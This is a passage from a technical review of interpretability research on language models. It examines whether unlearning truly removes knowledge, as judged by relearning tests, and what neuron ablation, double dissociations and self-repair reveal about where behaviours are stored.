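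Lo and colleagues describe such neurons as "primed" for relearning, though they warn that the precise relationship is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept responding to similar words whether or not they took up place names. (A model can also compensate for missing neurons within a single forward pass, without any retraining. That is self-repair, a separate effect.)

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

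Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish recovering facts from learning them anew. They took facts such as the years of different 20th-century events and divided them into two sets, T and V. They made the model unlearn both sets, retrained it on T and tested it on V. The facts in T are almost no help in guessing those in V, so if the answers in V come back, the model must still have had them after unlearning.

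Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their main results include only unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. They measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

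For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. That is far above what guessing could plausibly produce. The questions were multiple-choice, so if the original model scored 75%, a model that guessed among four answers would have a recovery rate of 33%.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates.

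The results were different for a set of random names and birth years that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. The researchers also ran the control for this set, in which a model that had never seen the birth years answered at most 31.2% of V correctly after training on T, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35% is therefore close to no recovery.

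Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge the model learned in its original training.

They also checked that their test can detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so the information was still in the model. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

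A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on T might not recover V if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model. The method also doesn't suit skills such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because training on one programming task improves performance on many others. Coding is hard to divide into independent parts, so a test of coding needs the control model instead.

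### Did the capability survive, or was it easy to learn again?

Fast recovery has two possible explanations. The capability may have survived elsewhere in the model, so that retraining only makes it accessible again. Or it may be gone, but the rest of the model makes it easy to relearn. A model that has lost Python but still knows other programming languages, English and arithmetic would probably relearn Python quickly.

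The first explanation fits Deeb and Roger's results, because a model could not work out a list of dates from its general knowledge. The second is a serious possibility for the entity-recognition models, which were retrained on thousands of labelled examples and still had neurons that responded to surnames and nationalities.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations on whole skills. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control model on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. By the usual standards this is perfect unlearning, because the control never saw Korean.

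Yet when both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the edited model learned it much faster. Both models knew English, so that can't explain the gap. Lee, Foote and colleagues also trained a third model to imitate the control in the same way, but starting from random weights, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. So in both cases something useful had survived in the old weights, even though the models' behaviour didn't show it.

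*Erase or Hide?* presents evidence that unlearned models suppress knowledge without removing it. Researchers applied five fine-tuning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts recovered a substantial share of the others. The researchers also measured how unlearning changed each neuron's influence on the forgotten answers. In most cases, influence against those answers grew much more than influence in their favour shrank.

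Someone who only wants to keep a capability from coming back may not care whether it survived pruning or the model learned it again. The difference matters more for claims about where the capability was stored. If it survived, the deleted neurons weren't the only place that held it, but they might have been if the model had to learn it again.

### Ablation and fine-tuning in the same test

Pochinkov and Schoots guessed that pruning removes a skill more deeply than fine-tuning does, but they didn't test it. The three-neuron layer used earlier shows why the guess is reasonable. We can take one gradient step from each of its two edited versions, back toward the original output of (3, 1) for the input (1, 1), with the same learning rate of 0.1.

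| Edit | Output after edit | Output after one step of retraining | Share of the lost first number recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 deleted | (1, 1) | (1.68, 1.4) | 34% |
| One gradient step | (1.44, 0.6) | (2.35, 1.07) | 58% |

The gradient edit only weakens neuron 1, and retraining strengthens it again. After deletion, retraining can't restore neuron 1, so any relearning has to happen through neuron 2. This is because the change to neuron 1's writing vector is proportional to its activity, which is zero, and the change to its reading vector is proportional to its writing vector, which is also zero.

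Deletion looks good in this example because neuron 1 accounted for nearly all of the unwanted output. In a real model, thousands of other neurons may contribute to the same skill, and retraining can strengthen any of them.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected neuron ablation to do better than gradient-based training after the model was retrained. In the closest test of that guess, the Python comparison by Sondej and colleagues, ablation did worse. This is weak evidence because the model was tiny, figures are missing, and there was no control model that had never been trained on Python.

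Two later studies, which use a finer kind of ablation, suggest the opposite. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) uses a method called PISCES to remove concepts such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break the vector that each feed-forward neuron writes into a small number of more interpretable features. It then finds features related to the concept, reverses them and rebuilds the vector. The neuron keeps its other features, so this isn't neuron ablation in the usual sense.

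To test relearning, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on encyclopedia text about each concept, after removing passages that contained the test answers. The comparison included RMU and ELM, two unlearning methods that use gradient-based training, and MEMIT, which edits individual facts by calculating a change to the weights. The table gives accuracy on questions about the concepts, as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

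| Method | Gemma 2 2B, edited | Gemma 2 2B, retrained | Llama 3.1 8B, edited | Llama 3.1 8B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |

PISCES lasted longest in Llama, though the model still regained well over half of its original accuracy. In Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES, but it reduced the model's general knowledge to 56.9% of its original level, compared with 97.2% for PISCES. A damaged model may relearn slowly just because it learns everything slowly, so low recovery is stronger evidence of lasting removal when the rest of the model is intact.

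In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that these methods left knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by small groups of related tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts the directions that belong to the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changes the vectors of at most 174 tokens per concept. They combined EMBER with a method that ablates concept directions in the feed-forward weights.

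After retraining, Llama with both edits correctly answered 35% of multiple-choice questions about the removed concepts. The unedited model had scored 84.4%, and guessing would give 25%. When the concepts were removed with RMU instead, the retrained model scored 70%, and with CRISP, another fine-tuning method, it scored 76%. Suslik and colleagues take these results as a sign that finding and editing specific directions is inherently more durable than fine-tuning.

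Adding EMBER to the fine-tuning methods also made their removal last longer, so that conclusion goes a bit far. In Llama, accuracy after relearning was 47% with EMBER and 70% without it for RMU, and 52% and 76% for CRISP. In Gemma, CRISP with EMBER ended at 42%, slightly better than the combination of two ablations, which rose 6 points from 37.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from editing a part of the model that other methods leave alone.

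Neither study reports a control model trained without the concept. Text with the answers removed can still help a model rule out wrong choices during retraining, so even the 35% may include some new learning.

### Fine-tuning designed to last

Fine-tuning methods also differ a lot in how well their removal lasts, and the amount of retraining in the test can change the result. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a score for remembered facts, where lower means more forgetting. RMU's score rose from 10.9 to 48.7 after 50 steps of retraining. A version of NPO still scored zero after 50 steps but reached 36.4 after 100. The retraining also raised the NPO model's score for general usefulness from 30.3 to 58.7, so some of it repaired damage from the unlearning.

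*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more durable result for JensUn, another gradient-based method. After 200 steps of retraining on two of the five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it correctly answered 9.

To prepare for relearning, Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy to regain the unwanted capability, and uses the copy's gradients to remove that capability from the main model. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning soon makes the relevant parts of the model inactive, so gradient descent can't find and erase them. Training the copy makes those parts active again.

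Sondej and colleagues think that changing only the neurons' reading weights worked best because these weights can switch a neuron off, and an inactive neuron receives no updates during retraining. This is consistent with the gradient formulas for ReLU neurons. But switching a neuron off may leave the vector it writes intact. In that case, the capability would remain suppressed during retraining without having been erased, so even slow relearning doesn't prove that the information is gone.

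Lee, Foote and colleagues took a less targeted approach. Since a model built from random weights had been slow to relearn, they tried moving an unlearned model part of the way back to random weights:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. They then trained the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which restores the wanted abilities without direct examples of the unwanted one. A larger α slows relearning, but the repair then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute. The method damages every weight, so it doesn't require knowing which neurons hold the capability.

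## If removing neurons breaks a behaviour, was it stored there?

A behaviour that breaks when a researcher zeroes some neurons was not necessarily stored in them. The model relied on those neurons for the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. But a model can rely on neurons that don't store the behaviour, and the damage can have several other explanations.

A computer chip is a good test of this inference because engineers know exactly what each part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped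 all three games. Removing some of the other 385 stopped only one game.

Each of these transistors is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, which the game happens to use. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. They think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because a game uses so many at once. Broad skills such as coding present the same difficulty in language models, since they also combine many operations.

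In a language model, the main alternatives to storage, and the controls that test them, are these:

| Other explanation for the damage | Control |
|---|---|
| Removing that many neurons would damage anything. | Remove equally many random neurons from the same layers. |
| The neurons serve many tasks. | Test unrelated tasks. |
| The neurons carry the input or the output format that the task needs. | Test a task with the same input and format that needs a different skill. |
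| The ablation pushed the model into an abnormal state. | Repeat it with another replacement value, and read what the model writes. |
| The measure picked up a small shift in probability. | Count how often the answer changes. |

### Is the damage specific to one task?

The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two models. In each model, a researcher zeroes 500 neurons at a time.

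| Neurons zeroed | Model X, addition | Model X, capital cities | Model Y, addition | Model Y, capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Random | 84 | 76 | 84 | 76 |
| Selected for addition | 30 | 27 | 30 | 72 |
| Selected for capital cities | 33 | 24 | 81 | 24 |

The scores for addition alone look equally convincing in both models. Zeroing the neurons selected for addition lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, while random neurons make little difference. Li and Subramani express this comparison as

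necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without selected units) / (accuracy of the intact model)

which is (84 − 30) / 90 = 0.6 in both cases. But in model X the same neurons are just as important for naming capital cities, so it would be a mistake to call them addition neurons.

Li and Subramani measure this with a second number, the specificity gap. It is how much accuracy on a task falls when they remove the units selected for that task, minus how much it falls on average when they remove units selected for other tasks. For addition, the gap is 60 − 57 = 3 points in model X and 60 − 9 = 51 points in model Y.

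They calculated both numbers for five real models on six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They selected units from 1,000 examples of each task and measured the damage on 200 others. The units were either single neurons or larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), and the choice made a great difference:

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
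|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's selected units that also recur in at least half the task's prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

With a different selection method, the gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points.

So the larger components resemble model X. A language model uses mostly the same heads and blocks for every sum, but it also uses them for science questions. Removing the components selected for another task damages addition about as much as removing those selected for addition. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 17 components were selected for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Such blocks probably do general work that every task requires.

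Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that addition didn't share with the task they compared it with, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The neurons are closer to model Y. Removing the few that recur across prompts badly damages most tasks, so those few matter. But the selections for two different sums typically have almost no neurons in common, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of neurons storing addition.

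The selection can also fail outright. Zeroing the neurons selected for one task, naming the person who receives an object, left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that these models are small and that larger ones may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. They also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, in case neurons were the wrong unit to analyse. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

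### Double dissociation

Model Y in the invented table shows a double dissociation. Removing one set of neurons damages its addition much more than its answers about capital cities, and removing the other set does the reverse. Researchers look for this pattern in patients with brain injuries.

The second half of the pattern matters because some tasks break more easily than others. If removing the addition neurons impairs addition but not the recall of capital cities, addition might simply be more fragile, and removing any set of neurons that size might have hurt it more. That explanation fails if removing another set of the same size impairs the recall of capitals but not addition.

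Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, provide the data for such a test with human languages. Their selector starts from how often a neuron is active on text in each language. They divide these frequencies by their total, so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

score(i) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share for language k. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens but only 3% of French and 3% of Spanish ones. Its shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and its score is 0.37. A neuron that was active on 60% of the tokens in all three languages would score 1.10, the maximum for three. A low score therefore means that the neuron favours one or two languages.

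Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those that were seldom active in any language. In the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, this gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. They zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for four of the languages:

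| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Chinese and French show a clear double dissociation. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese rating by 1.84 points and the French rating by 0.63, while zeroing the French neurons lowered the French rating by 1.69 and the Chinese rating by 0.61. Zeroing random neurons changed none of these ratings by more than 0.17.

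French and Spanish are much harder to separate. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating for French almost as much as zeroing the French neurons did. The Vietnamese neurons are the oddest case, because zeroing them lowered the ratings for French and Spanish slightly more than the rating for Vietnamese. Tang and colleagues report that zeroing a language's neurons significantly impairs answers in that language. This is true in every case, but the table offers little evidence that the Vietnamese neurons are specific to Vietnamese.

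Random neurons are also a weaker control than they seem, because the language neurons are concentrated in the first and last few layers, while neurons drawn at random from the whole model would mostly come from the middle. The double dissociation partly makes up for this, since the Chinese and French neurons are in similar layers and removing them still has different effects.

Tang and colleagues also used fine-tuning to look for weights specific to particular languages. They trained a separate copy of a smaller Llama 2 on instructions in each language and looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others. Zeroing those weights produced no clear language-specific pattern.

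Even a double dissociation, where removing one set of parts breaks only one behaviour and removing another set breaks only a second, doesn't prove that those parts store the behaviours. Jonas and Kording found transistors in a simulated microprocessor that were essential only to Donkey Kong and others that were essential only to Space Invaders, but neither game was stored in those transistors. The pattern rules out general fragility as the explanation, but two sets of parts can have different functions without either having the function the researcher assigned to it.

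### Content, input or format?

To answer a question in Chinese, a model has to read Chinese, know the answer and write it in Chinese. Removing neurons that contributed only to the reading or the writing would break the whole task.

The language neurons seem to be of this kind. Tang and colleagues asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. After they zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, it still described a climber who was excited to be there, but in a mixture of Traditional characters and English. The neurons' positions also fit this explanation. About 7,000 are in the second layer and more than 1,000 in each of the last four, compared with roughly 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a common internal form and the last layers convert the result back into words.

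Suppose a researcher had tested this model only on Chinese history, with questions in Chinese. Zeroing the neurons would probably have lowered the score, and the researcher could have concluded that those neurons store Chinese history. Asking the same questions in English would test that conclusion. A similar control for arithmetic is to show the model a sum and ask it to copy the first number, which involves the same input and the same kind of output but no calculation.

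In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found an attention head whose role in arithmetic seems to be mostly in producing output. The paper studied heads that three models with 7 to 8 billion weights needed for simple calculations and comparisons. In Qwen2.5 7B, one head dominated arithmetic. Quirke zeroed it at every token, then restored its normal activity at only some. Restoring it throughout the question repaired just 2% of the damage, so the head mattered mainly while the model was producing the answer. In further tests, the damage to the model's output wasn't specific to arithmetic.

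### Abnormal states and broken text

Setting a neuron's output to zero can do damage simply because that value never occurred in training. Li and Janson compared replacement values and estimated that this effect accounts for almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

Matched random controls don't fully solve this problem. A selector that favours active neurons tends to choose ones whose normal value is far from zero, while random neurons are mostly close to it. Zeroing the selected neurons then changes the running sum more, even if they carry no more information than the random ones. Repeating the ablation with a second replacement value, such as each neuron's mean, is a better check.

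When Li and Subramani repeated their ablations using the mean as the replacement value, the accuracy drops closely matched the earlier ones for heads and blocks (correlation 0.97) and somewhat less closely for neurons (0.80 or 0.86, depending on the selection method). So the contrast they drew between the two kinds of unit doesn't depend on the replacement value, but the result for a particular set of neurons might.

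Reading what the damaged model writes also helps. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies a test for aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, to models with damaged components. Damage to the feed-forward layers tended to produce vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt. In some cases, the model wrote only punctuation or repeated a word such as "the". A model in that condition scores zero on arithmetic, as it would on any test that requires a written answer.

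### A shift in probability or a different answer

Some studies report how much an ablation changed the probability of the right answer, but a large change in probability can leave the answer unchanged. In a grammar experiment that illustrates this, Niu and colleagues took the selector that Dai and colleagues had developed for facts and applied it to 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun.

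Grammatical number is about as localised in BERT as facts are, judging by that selector. The neuron shared by "these" and "those" passed the filters for every combination of either word with a noun. The one shared by "this" and "that" passed for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither passed for words of the opposite number. The neurons selected for grammar came from the same upper layers as those selected for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron also made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though Niu and colleagues hadn't used those words to find it.

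Editing the selected neurons in BERT multiplied the probability of "this" by about 4.2 and divided the probability of "these" by about 2.2, which shifted the odds between the two words by a factor of about 9. If "these" had been 100 times as likely as "this" before the edit, it would still be about 11 times as likely afterwards. That is why accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related sets of sentences.

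The problem also affects edits to facts. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits of the same kind changed a stated fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often before plural nouns, but English allows it before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron doesn't respond strictly to grammatical number. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons contain patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of a rule or a fact.

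The evidence about "scattered" supports this conclusion better than the small number of changed answers does. A few neurons could hold information about grammatical number while the rest of BERT held enough of the same information to keep the answer right. A ninefold shift in the odds is also a large effect for so few neurons, and it would change the answer whenever the original odds were close to even.

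### Moving the computation to another prompt

An ablation can pass all of these controls without showing what the units do. Quirke's main experiment tests the stronger prediction that if a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Given "25 minutes before 10:40", for example, the model should answer 11:05 instead of 10:15.

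Time arithmetic in Qwen is the most instructive case. Zeroing five selected heads reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most about 1.6 for any other type of question. A simple classifier could identify the type of question from the activity of the selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy, depending on the type. Quirke then restored the leading head's normal activity throughout the question, which repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

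When Quirke copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the addition prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as likely. But copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target also made the source prompt's answer more likely, by a factor of about 3.8. The head's activity therefore seems to carry something broad about the source prompt that makes its answer more likely, whatever the operation.

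Eight heads or groups of heads across the three models passed the first three tests and went on to this one. None transferred the operation. For three, the control copies had a similar effect. For the other five, the copied activity had almost no effect or a slight effect in the wrong direction.

This doesn't prove that the heads lack the computation. Quirke checked the general method with a direction in Qwen's internal activity already known to represent a task. Adding it raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify what to do, but it couldn't override a prompt that explicitly asked for another task. Overriding worked in a small model trained for the purpose, but in only one of three training runs. The operation may therefore have been in the heads without the test bringing it out, or it may have been spread over several heads and feed-forward blocks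 together. The experiment covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 prompts for each type.

### What a well-controlled ablation does establish

Defenders of localisation can reply that portability is a demanding test. A heart doesn't work outside the body, yet it's still reasonable to say that pumping happens in the heart. A good ablation study supports the more modest but still useful claim that, on prompts like those tested, the model relies on these neurons for this task far more than on an equal number of comparable neurons, and that other tasks rely on them less.

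*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a claim of this kind. The study used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Its six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion weights, far more than the models in most ablation studies.

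Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and had different answers. The selector, like one of Li and Subramani's, multiplied the difference in a neuron's activity between the two prompts by a gradient. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their activity with values from the altered version of the prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

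| Domain the neurons came from | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs, the average fall was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% between domains. This is a double dissociation among four domains, and the ablations of other domains' neurons also serve as controls of equal size. The models' text also changed as expected. Without the language neurons, they made grammatical mistakes but reasoned mostly as before, and without the physical-reasoning neurons, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

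These results are more informative than those from the chip's transistors, because the neurons for one task predicted which other tasks would suffer. Shared vocabulary is also unlikely to explain them fully. Han and colleagues selected neurons in the same way in GPT-2, which can represent words about objects and feelings but can't do the reasoning tasks. The selected neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

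The word "modular" may suggest more separation than the results show. The sets of neurons selected for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The replacement values were also harsher than a neutral constant, since activity from a prompt with a different answer can push the model toward a wrong answer. This is less of a concern because Han and colleagues report similar results when using zero or the mean instead. Social reasoning is the weakest case for a separate module, because replacing its neurons' activity damaged other social tasks less than the results in the other three domains would suggest.

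Any such claim also applies only to the kind of input that was tested. Han and colleagues kept only the prompt pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly, and they tested the choice of the next token, not long reasoning. In the three-neuron layer used earlier, neuron 1 would have seemed indispensable to a researcher who tested only the input (1, 0) and useless to one who tested only (−1, 1).

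## If removing neurons changes nothing, is the behaviour elsewhere?

A model may behave the same after a researcher removes some neurons, even if those neurons contributed to the behaviour. Other parts of the model may already do the same job, or may do more of it once the neurons are gone. A part that normally works against the behaviour may also weaken, which hides the loss even though nothing has replaced the removed neurons.

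### When either of two units is enough

Take two units, A and B, with activities a and b that both equal 1. Later neurons could combine them in at least three ways:

| How the units combine | Formula | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are required | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each adds half | (a + b) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

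If either unit is enough, removing one has no effect and removing both destroys the output. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both are required, each removal destroys the output, and the same researcher would credit each unit with all of it. Researchers call the mismatch an interaction:

interaction = (damage from removing both) − (damage from removing A) − (damage from removing B)

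Suppose a behaviour is scored from 0 to 1. The effect of ablating two units together, minus the sum of their separate effects, is 1 when either unit is enough for the behaviour, −1 when both are required, and 0 when each adds half. So single-ablation effects add up to the joint effect only if the units contribute independently or their interactions cancel.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They found all three among the components that handle a simple naming task, which were mostly attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

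Facts seem to have some of the same redundancy at the level of neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) starts from neurons that a selector has linked to a fact and looks among them for sets that can substitute for each other. Suppressing either set alone barely lowers the probability of the right answer, but at least one set must be active. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the search to larger sets, because a fact may need more than two neurons.

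Each set may also serve facts that the other doesn't, so they aren't simply spare copies. The model needs at least one of them for the shared fact, but either is enough. If someone zeroed only the first set and saw no change, they would be wrong to conclude that this set had nothing to do with the fact.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the two-unit example, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In real models, however, later parts can change their output when an earlier part is missing. This is called self-repair, and it happens without retraining.

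Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first reported this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and a few "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name, which they called backup name movers, began to do so.

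To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. A unit's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the right answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researcher ablates the unit and lets the rest of the model respond. Then

self-repair = direct effect − fall in the score

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. We might expect the score to fall by more than 0.5, because later parts of the model also lose an input they rely on.

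McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often compensated by contributing more. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

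Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes models to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B has backups despite being trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes accidentally break parts of a network, which would make backups useful during training.

These ablations removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one attention head at a time from models in several families, and used ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. Self-repair still occurred, mainly in the later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. Self-repair for the same head could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that the model did better without the head.

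Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads are a distinct kind of head. On ordinary text, the supposed backups sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. They also start copying names when given the input that the main name movers normally get. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal never appears, so a later head does the job. This explanation doesn't seem to cover every head, since some basic types show little sign of self-repair.

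### Repair without a replacement

Self-repair can be high even when no other unit has taken over. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. The neuron never helped to produce the answer, and removing it alone would raise the score.

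In Chinchilla 7B, late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer is ablated. This accounts for a good part of the Hydra effect. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from late feed-forward layers lowering the score less, and hardly any came from other attention layers.

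McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, show that one attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a predicted word if that word has already appeared in the text. If a researcher removes the heads that were copying the word, this head suppresses it less, which partly offsets the removal. They estimate that this explains 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

When Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, they traced some of the weaker opposition to single feed-forward neurons. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons helped on different text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. These experiments don't show how a model responds when neurons are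 removed instead of heads.

Some self-repair has even less to do with the behaviour, because no unit changes what it does. Before a model converts its running sum into scores, it rescales the sum to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 points, and removing it makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

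Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the size of the sum. Setting one head's output to zero led to this amplification on every token they examined, compared with about 91% of tokens when they replaced the output with the head's output on other text.

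### Looking for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the naming task in GPT-2 small to measure how much the backups do. They measured success by the margin, which is the right name's score minus the other name's score. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the single removals added together, as one would expect if the heads can partly replace each other.

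To check whether the backups' response protected the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal output. The margin fell by a further 0.57, making the total loss 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response had therefore prevented about two-thirds of the loss.

Their method for finding backups starts from a set of units that the researcher already knows to be important. It removes each other unit twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost the known set:

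score(u) = (effect of removing u after the known set) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

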